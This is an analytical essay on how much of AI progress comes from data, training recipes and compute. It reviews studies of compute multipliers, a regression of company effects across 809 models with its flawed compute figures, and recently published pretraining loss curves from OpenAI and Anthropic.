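Gundlach and colleagues held the dataset fixed in their experiments, while Patel and Han (2026) varied it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (the network design, optimizer and training settings) and a public training dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick the text most likely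 to improve a model.

Patel and Han then crossed the recipes with the datasets and trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss depends on the text and so can't be compared fairly across datasets. To get a multiplier, they looked for the smallest budget at which a newer dataset or recipe matched the older one's score.

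At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7× gain. On a logarithmic scale, data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The two improvements seemed mostly independent. Adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. But that does not mean the compute multipliers can be multiplied together. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, whereas the joint gain Patel and Han measured, 1.57× a year, compounds to only about 15× over six years. By that measure, the newer recipes added little once a developer had the newest data.

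Patel and Han think the work on recipes mattered mainly because it made larger training runs possible. As networks, context lengths and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and calculations slow down greatly. Much research on models has gone into removing these obstacles, which don't arise when training a model with 10^19 FLOP. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, similarly argues that scaling works only with very careful engineering, which helps explain why the field took so long to discover scaling.

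Better data may also matter less in large models. A small network has little capacity, so junk in the training text crowds out something useful, while a large one can absorb far more text, including mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less to train on, and dozens of passes over a small clean dataset work worse than one pass over a larger, dirtier one. This shortage is worse for frontier developers because they train on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper Forethought cites, found that filtering helped less as compute grew, until no filtering at all was best.

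Patel and Han tuned only the learning rate with much care, and they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars. The choice of benchmark also favours some datasets. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES tests little of what models learn from those sources.

### Evidence from training speed contests

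The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The dataset is fixed and the model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token. Each record comes with its code and training curves, so the contest's history of improvements in method is unusually complete.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for this task fell by about 30× from 2019 to 2026, or 1.6× a year. Nearly all the time saved since the contest began in 2024 came from using fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1×. Changes to the network's design were the largest category, according to labels that the AI model Claude assigned and Gundlach spot-checked.

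The contest partly supports the laboratory experiments. Gains were about the same size in the small and medium tracks, so the benefit of these tricks does not seem to grow with scale. But the experiments predict a gain of 2.85× for 2019 to 2023, the period both cover, while the contest implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that contestants overfitted their methods to one loss target at one model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the winning tricks probably won't work in larger models.

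Gundlach attributes less of the improvement to data quality than Patel and Han do. Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2's score on one benchmark using fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text, compared with apparently 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had trained on a small dataset many times over, whereas Karpathy didn't repeat any text. Gundlach guesses that better data alone, with the amount of text held equal, gave a 2× to 4× gain, and that much of the rest came from knowing how much text to use and not repeating it.

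Patel and Han's 12× is more likely to come from the difference between benchmarks, or from their newest dataset being more recent than Karpathy's, than from repeated text. Repetition probably isn't the reason because, at 10^19 FLOP, the usual split between network size and text calls for about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText could supply without repeats.

### Which of these parts a lab can hide

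A dataset is easier to hide than a network design. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can read its architecture from the files, but can't recover the training text or how the developer chose it. Closed labs hide both the architecture and the data. If data accounts for most of the recent gain, even developers who release their weights may be withholding the more valuable part of their methods.

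Patel and Han's 12× figure, however, came entirely from public datasets, most of them selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A lab's private filtering rules give it an advantage only to the extent that they beat the public ones, which have been improving fast. The experiment did not cover text that labs buy from experts or generate with other models, where a private advantage might well be larger.

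Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that from 2022 to 2024 labs mainly enlarged models and datasets and improved data quality, while core training methods stayed essentially the same. Since then, large developers have begun to adopt bigger changes, such as Muon, a possible replacement for the Adam optimizer, and a compressed form of attention from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These examples show that methods have started to change again, but because both are public, they don't show that the important changes are secret.

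One older comparison hints at private know-how. In the discussion around *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to a post by Steven Byrnes on algorithmic progress, a participant asked why DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, looked better than the openly released Pythia and Cerebras models of 2023. Another answered "mostly no comment", but thought the two later teams had made no simple mistake and were just behind the DeepMind of 2021. This is one person's reading of one comparison, but many small unpublished improvements in data and tuning would produce this sort of gap, which ablations of published methods cannot detect.

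In his own post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes accepts that the cost of running a model of a given capability has been falling about 3× a year, but thinks that distillation from ever better models explains most of the fall. Distillation depends on access to a strong model's outputs. A lab that sells such access can restrict distillation, but can't prevent it merely by keeping its training methods secret.

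### Reasoning training

The experiments described so far concern pretraining. The biggest recent change in method was in the training that follows, where labs began using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach models to reason at length before replying. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They compared o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, and asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores. To convert scores into compute, they used the relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores in other models. On the science questions of GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems, GPT-4o would have needed on the order of 10× more.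 They estimated that about half the benefit remained when the model answered without its long reasoning, and that the other half came from the reasoning itself, which requires extra compute for every answer.

Epoch AI described the improvement as being as big as the transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". This kind of training suits mathematics and science questions because their answers can be checked, so the multiplier could be far smaller for writing an essay. The 10× figure is also for early reasoning models and may be too low for later ones.

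Reasoning training is the clearest case in this section of a large gain that began as a secret. OpenAI announced o1 without publishing the training method, which on some tasks was perhaps equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute, but rivals soon had reasoning models of their own. In the version of the essay posted for discussion, Beren also ranks this training as the main truly algorithmic advance of recent years, but stresses that it depends on the right datasets, which for reinforcement learning are collections of problems whose answers can be checked reliably.

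Forethought thinks the gain from reasoning training probably grows with scale. A model too weak to succeed occasionally has nothing to learn from, and small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought calls this evidence suggestive and knows of no study that measures how the gain changes with compute.

### How a lab measures its own gains

The finding that gains depend on scale has led some researchers to doubt forecasts of much faster AI progress. In these forecasts, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods so quickly that capability rises rapidly even with a fixed stock of chips. If most of the apparent gain from past improvements in method depended on growth in compute, progress with fixed compute should be slower than the record suggests. Using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that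 the gain of 21,400× shrinks to 155× if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout.

Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, accepts the direction of this argument but thinks the effect is small for the figures that AI companies probably use. In his mixture-of-experts example, which uses invented numbers, nearly all of the fourfold gain at 10^25 FLOP comes from growth in compute after the method was discovered.

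This error is much smaller when a lab compares each new model with the previous year's methods. In Davidson's other invented example, with models from 2025 and 2026, that comparison gave a multiplier of about three. To remove the effect of scale, the lab would train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model, the corrected multiplier is 2.5. Compute only tripled between the two measurements, so scale dependence inflated the result only slightly.

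Scale dependence can therefore be a small correction or a huge one, depending on how long a period the comparison covers and how much compute grew in that time. Davidson guesses that rumours of labs improving their methods tenfold a year come from comparisons with recent models. His conclusion depends on that guess and on the gap between 3 and 2.5, which no lab has published for real models. He asks the companies to release the data.

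By the same reasoning, a developer with a thousandth of a lab's compute could copy a secret, scale-dependent method perfectly and still gain much less than the lab's internal multiplier suggests.

### What a secret is worth to a developer with little compute

If Google had never published the transformer and someone had leaked it, the same document would have helped a developer with more compute far more. The gain over an LSTM would have been a factor of six to eight for a developer with 10^15 FLOP, and several hundred for one with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if the extrapolation is roughly right.

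*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* presents a simple model of the extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, even much better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips. Real methods are rarely that extreme, but a small company or university that obtained a frontier lab's most scale-dependent secrets would similarly gain little from them without more compute.

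Such a developer is also unlikely to discover the method alone, because at small scale it looks unremarkable or even harmful. Josephson concludes that large clusters give labs an advantage in research as well as in training, because labs can test ideas at scales where the benefit appears. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of H100 chips, far more than most outsiders can afford.

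The advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes more obvious as runs get larger, so a rival with a comparable cluster needs less skill to notice it. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had yet invented the transformer. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by 100×, rather than the 1,000× of a well-built one, and researchers could hardly miss a gap that large. A lab will therefore struggle to keep a strongly scale-dependent method from the developers who could do the most with it, even though it can keep the method from those who could do the least.

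The protection against small developers also weakens over time. As chips get cheaper, many more companies will be able to afford a run that only a few can afford today, and a stolen or leaked method that was worth little to them at first will become more useful even if no one improves it.

A leading lab's secret rules for filtering data, by contrast, could help a university more than they would help another leading lab, if Patel and Han are right that small models benefit most from carefully chosen text. But the university can already download a dataset that is, at its scale, twelve times as efficient as the one the public had in 2019.

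## Separating one company's advantage from progress shared by all

Whitfill objected that using a single formula for every lab confuses better methods with bigger training runs. Mertens and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) avoid part of this problem by giving each major developer its own term, called the company effect. This keeps a developer's consistently better methods from distorting the estimate of compute's effect.

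They applied this to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most came from a leaderboard of open-weight models that Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, maintained until March 2025. They measured capability by MMLU-Pro score, corrected for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute by looking up how many tokens each developer had used and multiplying that by the number of parameters and by six.

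The sample of 809 models is smaller than it looks because many leaderboard entries are modified copies of other models. Just 211 base models account for 770 entries, and each copy inherits its base's token count. Only 122 of the models come from the ten companies that have their own term. Companies with large closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts, so the team used an outsider's estimates for 16 models.

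### From a company effect to a multiplier

The formula is a linear regression:

Y = β₀ + β_c log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

Y is the log-odds of the score and C is training compute. δ_t covers everything that changed across the field by period t, ν_j is the company effect of developer j, and ε is the remaining variation specific to the individual model. The three periods each last nine to twelve months. The baseline for the company effects is a group of small developers outside the ten.

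A company effect is in log-odds, which mean little by themselves. To turn one into a compute multiplier M, we ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds β_c log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. Setting that equal to ν_j and solving gives:

M = 10^(ν_j / β_c)

The estimated compute coefficient, β_c, is 0.789, and OpenAI's company effect is 0.805. Dividing the company effect by the coefficient gives 1.02, and 10 to the power of 1.02 is about 10. A small developer would therefore need about ten times OpenAI's training compute to get the same score in the same period. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 gives a ratio of 0.36 and a multiplier of 2.3×. OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is the ratio of the two multipliers, about 4.6×.

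The same calculation for all ten companies gives the multipliers below. The ranges extend 1.96 standard errors either side of each effect, with the compute coefficient fixed at 0.789.

| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Multiplier over small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61× | 41–92× |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5× | 37–99× |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23× | 9–57× |
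| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13× | 0.2–950× |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10× | 0.2–550× |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9× | 0.2–380× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7× | 2–22× |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6× | 2–19× |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5× | 1–23× |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3× | 0.6–8× |

Surprisingly, Nvidia and Microsoft, which were not known for the strongest models of the time, come out far ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Taken at face value, the largest gap among the companies with the strongest closed models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) is about twofold, so most of whatever they know that small developers don't is common to all four.

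But the ranges are too wide to support much of this. The data are compatible with OpenAI being anywhere from five times less efficient than a small developer to 550 times more efficient, and the ranges for Anthropic and xAI are also too wide. Mertens and colleagues find clear evidence of company effects in general, but most of it comes from companies with many open-weight models. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

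Letting the compute coefficient vary as well would probably widen OpenAI's range, since that coefficient has a standard error of 0.192. OpenAI's models are much larger than those of the small developers, so if compute matters less than the regression suggests, more of OpenAI's high scores must come from the company. Each unit of company effect would also convert into a bigger multiplier. Nvidia's and Microsoft's effects look precise partly because many of their models are small, so an error in the compute coefficient changes the comparison little.

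The estimates also depend on which models are in the sample. The team reran the regression on the ten major developers alone, then separately on the larger and smaller halves of their models. OpenAI's edge over DeepSeek is 1.9× among all 122 models and 4.2× among the 61 larger ones. Among the larger models, every other company comes out more than 20,000 times as efficient as Nvidia, the regression's baseline. No real difference in methods could be that big, and a few weak Nvidia models are the likely cause. Each company effect is an average over that company's models in the data, and some companies have very few.

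### Progress shared by the whole field

The period terms measure what improved for everyone. The effect for the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) is 0.692, which converts to a multiplier of 7.5×. This is how many times more compute it would have taken to reach a given score in the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) than in the last. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the yearly rate is about 3.5×, close to several estimates from other methods.

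However, all the measured progress came between the first and second periods. The effect had already reached 0.702, or 7.8×, in the second period and did not grow in the third. It seems unlikely that the field stopped improving in 2024, and a change in the mix of models on the leaderboard could produce the same pattern.

The shared gain also varies a lot between samples. Among the major developers' models it is 2.2×, too small to distinguish from no progress in the regression. It is 1.7× for the smaller half and about 50× for the larger half. The 7.5× figure for the full sample mostly reflects improvement in the average leaderboard entry, and most entries come from small developers.

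Shared progress can include unpublished methods. If several labs discover a method independently, or an employee takes it from one company to another, its effect appears in the period term once enough developers use it. If only the leading labs have it, it raises their company effects instead. The regression gives each company one constant advantage for the whole two and a half years, so if one lab discovers a method in 2024, the company effect captures it poorly and most of the gain ends up in the remainder for individual models.

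### Models from the same company

The differences that remain after the regression removes each company's average are large. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 10th percentile for compute efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems that the team used as a second test, it would need 186 times as much.

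If a company could apply its secrets to any model it trained, its models should be more alike in efficiency than they are. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning explain the spread. Some of the spread must also come from errors in the compute figures, which the regression can't separate from real differences in efficiency.

The team also divided the variation in scores among compute, shared progress and company effects. The amount credited to each factor depends on the order in which they are added to the regression, so the team averaged over every possible order (a Shapley decomposition). Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, company effects about 14%, and shared progress less than either. The largest part, 47%, is specific to individual models. Among the major developers, compute explains 45%.

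### Why the company matters less at the frontier

To study the frontier, the team compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. For each model, they added up the estimated contributions of compute, period, company and model in log-odds. Compute's share of the total was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the team's research group, puts compute's share of frontier performance at 80 to 90 percent.

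These percentages describe the level of capability, so they depend on the amount of compute one starts counting from. The published coefficients give both figures if the starting point is about 10^17.9 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 70B used. Starting from 10^21 FLOP would give 62% and 84%.

The growth between the two models doesn't need a starting point:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in compute |
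|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | 5,000× |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5× |
| Company (OpenAI instead of Meta) | +0.3 | 2.2× |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 1/50 |
| Total | +2.5 | about 1,700× |

The improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was smaller than the difference in compute alone would predict, because GPT-4.5 did much worse relative to OpenAI's usual standard than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

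Mertens and colleagues contrast this with the smallest major-developer models that reach a corrected score of 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 did so with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with 10^21.4, a fiftyfold reduction. Using less compute lowered the score by 1.4 in log-odds, while shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the switch from Google to Nvidia raised it by 0.8. When the team included models from small developers, the reduction in compute was close to 8,000-fold.

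Much of the contrast comes from what each comparison holds fixed. The regression gives a company the same multiplier at every model size, so OpenAI's tenfold advantage adds 0.8 to the log-odds for small and large models alike. In the frontier comparison, compute grew 5,000-fold, so a factor of ten looks small. In the comparison at 15%, the score barely changed while compute fell, so better methods must account for the whole reduction in compute.

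There may also be real reasons. Experiments on small models are cheap, so a company can try many more recipes. A small model can also learn from a larger one, while the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. The team also tested directly whether size and efficiency are related. Companies whose models are ten times larger than others of the same period have multipliers about 6.6 lower on average, but the estimate is so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

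From these results they conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant at the frontier without superior access to compute. This is plausible over several years, in which compute can grow a thousandfold. The argument is weaker for labs competing in the same year, because their largest training runs differ by far less than 5,000×. If OpenAI really had a 4.6× advantage in method over DeepSeek, DeepSeek could match it with 4.6 times the compute. But if two labs had equal clusters, they would differ only in what the regression attributes to company and model.

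### What happens if the compute figures are wrong

Any error in a lab's compute goes straight into its multiplier. Suppose the dataset records ten times too much compute for every one of a lab's models. The term β_c log₁₀(C) is then too high by exactly β_c, and because the scores haven't changed, the company effect has to fall by β_c to compensate. The estimated multiplier becomes:

10^((ν_j − β_c)/β_c) = M/10

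Overstating a lab's compute tenfold therefore understates its multiplier tenfold. If the compute figures for all of OpenAI's models were ten times too high, its true company effect would be 0.805 + 0.789 = 1.594, and its multiplier about 105× instead of 10×. Understating compute overstates the multiplier in the same way. This assumes the compute coefficient stays fixed, which is reasonable if the errors affect only a few of the 809 models.

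For the large closed models, the figures come from a table by Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst (not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study). Thompson (2026) says he combines several clues, including prices, the chips available to each lab, rumours, and private information from the labs. He treats his figures as the middle of a range, with a possible error of about a factor of two. xAI later confirmed his estimate that Grok 3 had 3 trillion parameters. For GPT-4o, his figures of 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens imply 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well within Epoch AI's range of 1 to 5 × 10^25. A method that infers size from how many obscure facts a model gets right puts GPT-4o at about 720 billion parameters, though Thompson notes that this measures knowledge rather than literal size.

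One of his clues is benchmark performance, including MMLU-Pro, which makes the estimates partly circular. If an analyst infers from a high score that the model must be large, a lab with unusually good methods will look like one with an unusually large training run. Compute will then appear to explain the score in the regression. Anthropic has said that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

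GPT-4.5 matters most because the frontier result depends on it. Mertens and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^27.6). The *Models Table* now lists it at 4.5 trillion parameters. At that size, the compute estimate implies almost 150 trillion training tokens, ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

The hardware suggests a much lower number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a typical rate for a large run, the total would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full theoretical speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic would reach only 1.4 × 10^27. Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs gives a still lower figure of 6.4 × 10^25, inferred from benchmark scores. That method is typically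 off by a factor of 2.2 and has its own circularity, since it infers compute from performance.

The published coefficients make it possible to see how much this matters:

| Training compute of GPT-4.5 | Basis | Growth in compute since Llama 2 70B | Part of the rise in log-odds from compute | Compute share of GPT-4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | Mertens and colleagues | 5,000× | 115% | 88% |
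| 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Middle of the hardware range | 330× | 78% | 77% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark scores | 80× | 59% | 72% |

With the hardware estimate, the compute share of the top score stays at 77% instead of rising to 88%, and with the lower figure it falls. Compute is still the largest single contributor in every row, so the broad conclusion still holds, but these estimates don't support the claim that the frontier is becoming more dependent on compute. The odd result that GPT-4.5 was 50 times less efficient than expected, compared with Llama 2 70B, also largely disappears. The simplest explanation for that result is an inflated compute figure.

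### Counting parameters that a model doesn't use

Mertens and colleagues anticipated doubts about the closed models. Their main response is to drop the 16 models with estimated figures and repeat the full analysis on the other 793. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published its size and training data. Compute still contributes the most to its improvement over Llama 2 70B.

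The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is 18 times too high. The model uses mixture of experts, so only some of its parameters are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token applies to the active parameters, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The study's figure matches the result of applying the rule to all 671 billion.

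The training time confirms this. DeepSeek reports that pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. To perform 10^25.8 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run at about three times its theoretical maximum, even in the fast 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. With the lower figure, the chips would have run at an ordinary speed.

Correcting the compute reverses the result of the check, which was meant to show that the finding doesn't depend on guesses about closed models. DeepSeek-V3's corrected score of 73.2% is about 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama 2 70B's. (The paper prints a total of 2.5, apparently carried over from the comparison with GPT-4.5.) The team attributes 1.5 of the rise to compute. With the correct figure of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, compute would contribute only about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the rise, and better methods and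 data would have to explain the rest.

Counting every parameter in a mixture-of-experts model hides the design's benefit, because the regression counts the training compute it saves as compute used. This lowers the estimate of shared progress wherever the design became common, and could be one reason the shared gain seems to stop after the middle period. Thompson's table also counts total parameters, so the same error may affect closed models, whose developers mostly don't say which design they use.

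The dataset also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was. If it overstated the compute of all DeepSeek's models by 18×, the company's multiplier would be 41× instead of 2.3×. The real correction is smaller because DeepSeek has also released models without mixture of experts. Still, an average overstatement of 4.6× would cancel OpenAI's measured edge if OpenAI's own figures were right. They probably aren't, and correcting GPT-4.5 would raise OpenAI's multiplier too. We can't tell from the study which company had better methods.

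### What else a company effect contains

Even with perfect compute figures, a company effect would measure more than secret algorithms. Nvidia has the largest company effect in the table, and part of it comes from its Minitron models. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made them. The researchers started with a 15.6-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, removed the parts that contributed least, and retrained the rest to imitate the original. Retraining the 4-billion-parameter version took 94 billion tokens.

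The study's 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron 4B corresponds to the retraining alone. Training the original, larger model took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, some 300 times as much. Nvidia already had that model, so it needed only the retraining compute to produce the small one. A rival that learned the method but had no such model to start from would get nowhere near a 61× gain. Nvidia also published the method, so the measured advantage does not come from a secret technique.

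Microsoft's effect has a similar explanation. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that Microsoft's earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Phi-4 surpassed GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions, and they take this as evidence that their data generation and post-training add something beyond distillation. Both distillation and Microsoft's own methods could contribute to its effect, and a single company effect doesn't separate them.

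Preparing models for tests also raises a company's measured efficiency. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines the growing practice of using knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. This practice distorts comparisons between models, though the paper doesn't classify it as cheating, since the developer need not have seen the actual questions. A company that includes many multiple-choice science questions in its training data will score higher on MMLU-Pro for the same compute, and the regression will count this as efficiency even if the model is no better at anything else.

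These ingredients mostly make the company effect larger than the value of the company's secret algorithms. Their influence is also greatest for small models, which is another reason to distrust the 61× figure as a guide to what a frontier lab could gain by keeping its algorithms secret.

### The other robustness checks

Mertens and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on other choices in their method. They replaced the three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend over months, in case a company's release schedule had influenced its effect. They made the S-shaped curve that links compute to scores steeper or flatter towards the top. They added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the list of major developers. The company effects and the division of variance changed little each time.

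On MATH Level 5, the compute share of the top score fell slightly, from 75% to 73%, while the shared gain rose from 7.5× to 11×. Company effects also contributed somewhat more to progress in mathematics. This suggests that some developers had focused on mathematics, and that a company's advantage depends on the test.

The team also checked whether compute became more effective over time, as it should if new methods help larger runs more. The regression framework comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which assumes that model families differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into capability. When the team let the compute coefficient vary by period, they estimated 0.64 for the first period, 0.77 for the second and 0.80 for the third. These differences are not statistically significant, so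 the team found no evidence of a change. But the standard errors are larger than the differences, so the test could easily miss the kind of scale-dependent innovation that Gundlach and colleagues found in the transformer.

The coefficient is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. Inflated compute figures for the largest models could cause some of that difference, since they spread the same scores over a wider range of compute. A company effect of 0.805 is worth 10× compute with the overall coefficient, but 53× with the coefficient for larger models.

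None of these checks replaces total parameters with active ones, and none can make up for the omission of reasoning models. The team left out ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no data on the compute they use to work through a problem. When the team added them back, the division of variance stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

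The omission matters because reasoning training was probably the most valuable new method of the period. OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-5, came out five months after the dataset ends. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but advances in post-training helped it do better on many useful tasks, including coding.

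## What the leading labs say and disclose about their own methods

Outsiders have to estimate how much training compute the leading labs use and how good their methods are. The labs know, but until late 2026 their staff offered mostly opinions and few numbers.

The boldest claim came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the breakthroughs American labs were working on would matter more within a few years than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. He was arguing that the labs and the US government should guard these methods from Chinese spies. He later started an investment fund that bets on rapid AI progress.

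Part of Aschenbrenner's case was an extrapolation. Compute efficiency had been improving by about 3.2× a year (half an order of magnitude), and the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. At that rate, a lab that shared nothing would be 10× ahead after two years and 100× ahead after four, if its rivals made no advances of their own. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, but he didn't measure their lead at the time. He granted that open models were still good, because the basic ideas behind them were public.

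He also thought labs would soon run out of internet text, after which extra compute would do little for a developer who lacked methods for getting past that limit, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data. A compute multiplier can't measure the value of such a method, because no amount of compute can replace it. Reasoning training became one of the most valuable new methods, but rivals had their own versions soon after OpenAI announced o1.

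In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei wrote that every frontier company regularly finds compute multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and once in a while 10×. He guessed that the total came to about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× implied by Hernandez and Brown's work in 2020. About eight small gains, or two medium ones, would make up a year's progress if they didn't overlap. Amodei gave no data for the guess. He also counted more efficient use of hardware, which the usual definition of a compute multiplier leaves out. His account supported his argument that DeepSeek's cheap model was roughly on trend and that the US should keep restricting chip exports.

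Amodei's 4× is a yearly rate of progress, so the advantage it gives a lab over a rival depends on how far behind the rival is. At that rate, a six-month lead gives a 2× advantage, a 20-month lead 10×, and a 40-month lead 100×. People who agree about the rate can therefore still disagree enormously about how much a lab's secrets matter, because they disagree about how long the lab stays ahead.

Sceptics thought the leading labs' secret advantage was small. In an online discussion in late 2024, one participant put their lead over published algorithms at no more than 2×. Another pointed to Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had trained with conservative methods, described in detail, and about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It came close to the best closed models. If the closed models had used similar compute and had a large secret algorithmic advantage, they should have been far ahead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of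 Anthropic, drew a similar lesson from a paper by the Chinese company Tencent. He thought the work was generally very competent, and that the only key difference from Western models was that Tencent had used less compute.

The Llama comparison is decent evidence about pretraining in 2024. But it depends on outside estimates of the closed models' compute, and the participant who made the comparison excluded o1 because nobody knew how much compute its training method saved.

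### Two loss curves

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that labs use pretraining loss in shared safety standards and published OpenAI's own record as a first step. The loss on a held-out part of OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' short summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased OpenAI model, whose loss of 0.732 was lower than the 0.761 of GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest released model.

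Kaplan responded on December 4 with Anthropic's curve. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet, lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, where it stayed for three successive Sonnet models. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an internal model reached 0.225 in November. Between those last two, loss fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the average rate of the previous three years. Anthropic's curve has therefore steepened too, though much less than OpenAI's.

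The steepening is surprising because, under a scaling law, each year's fall in loss should be smaller than the last if compute grows by the same factor every year and methods don't change. Something must have changed, such as the growth rate of compute, the methods, the data or the measurement.

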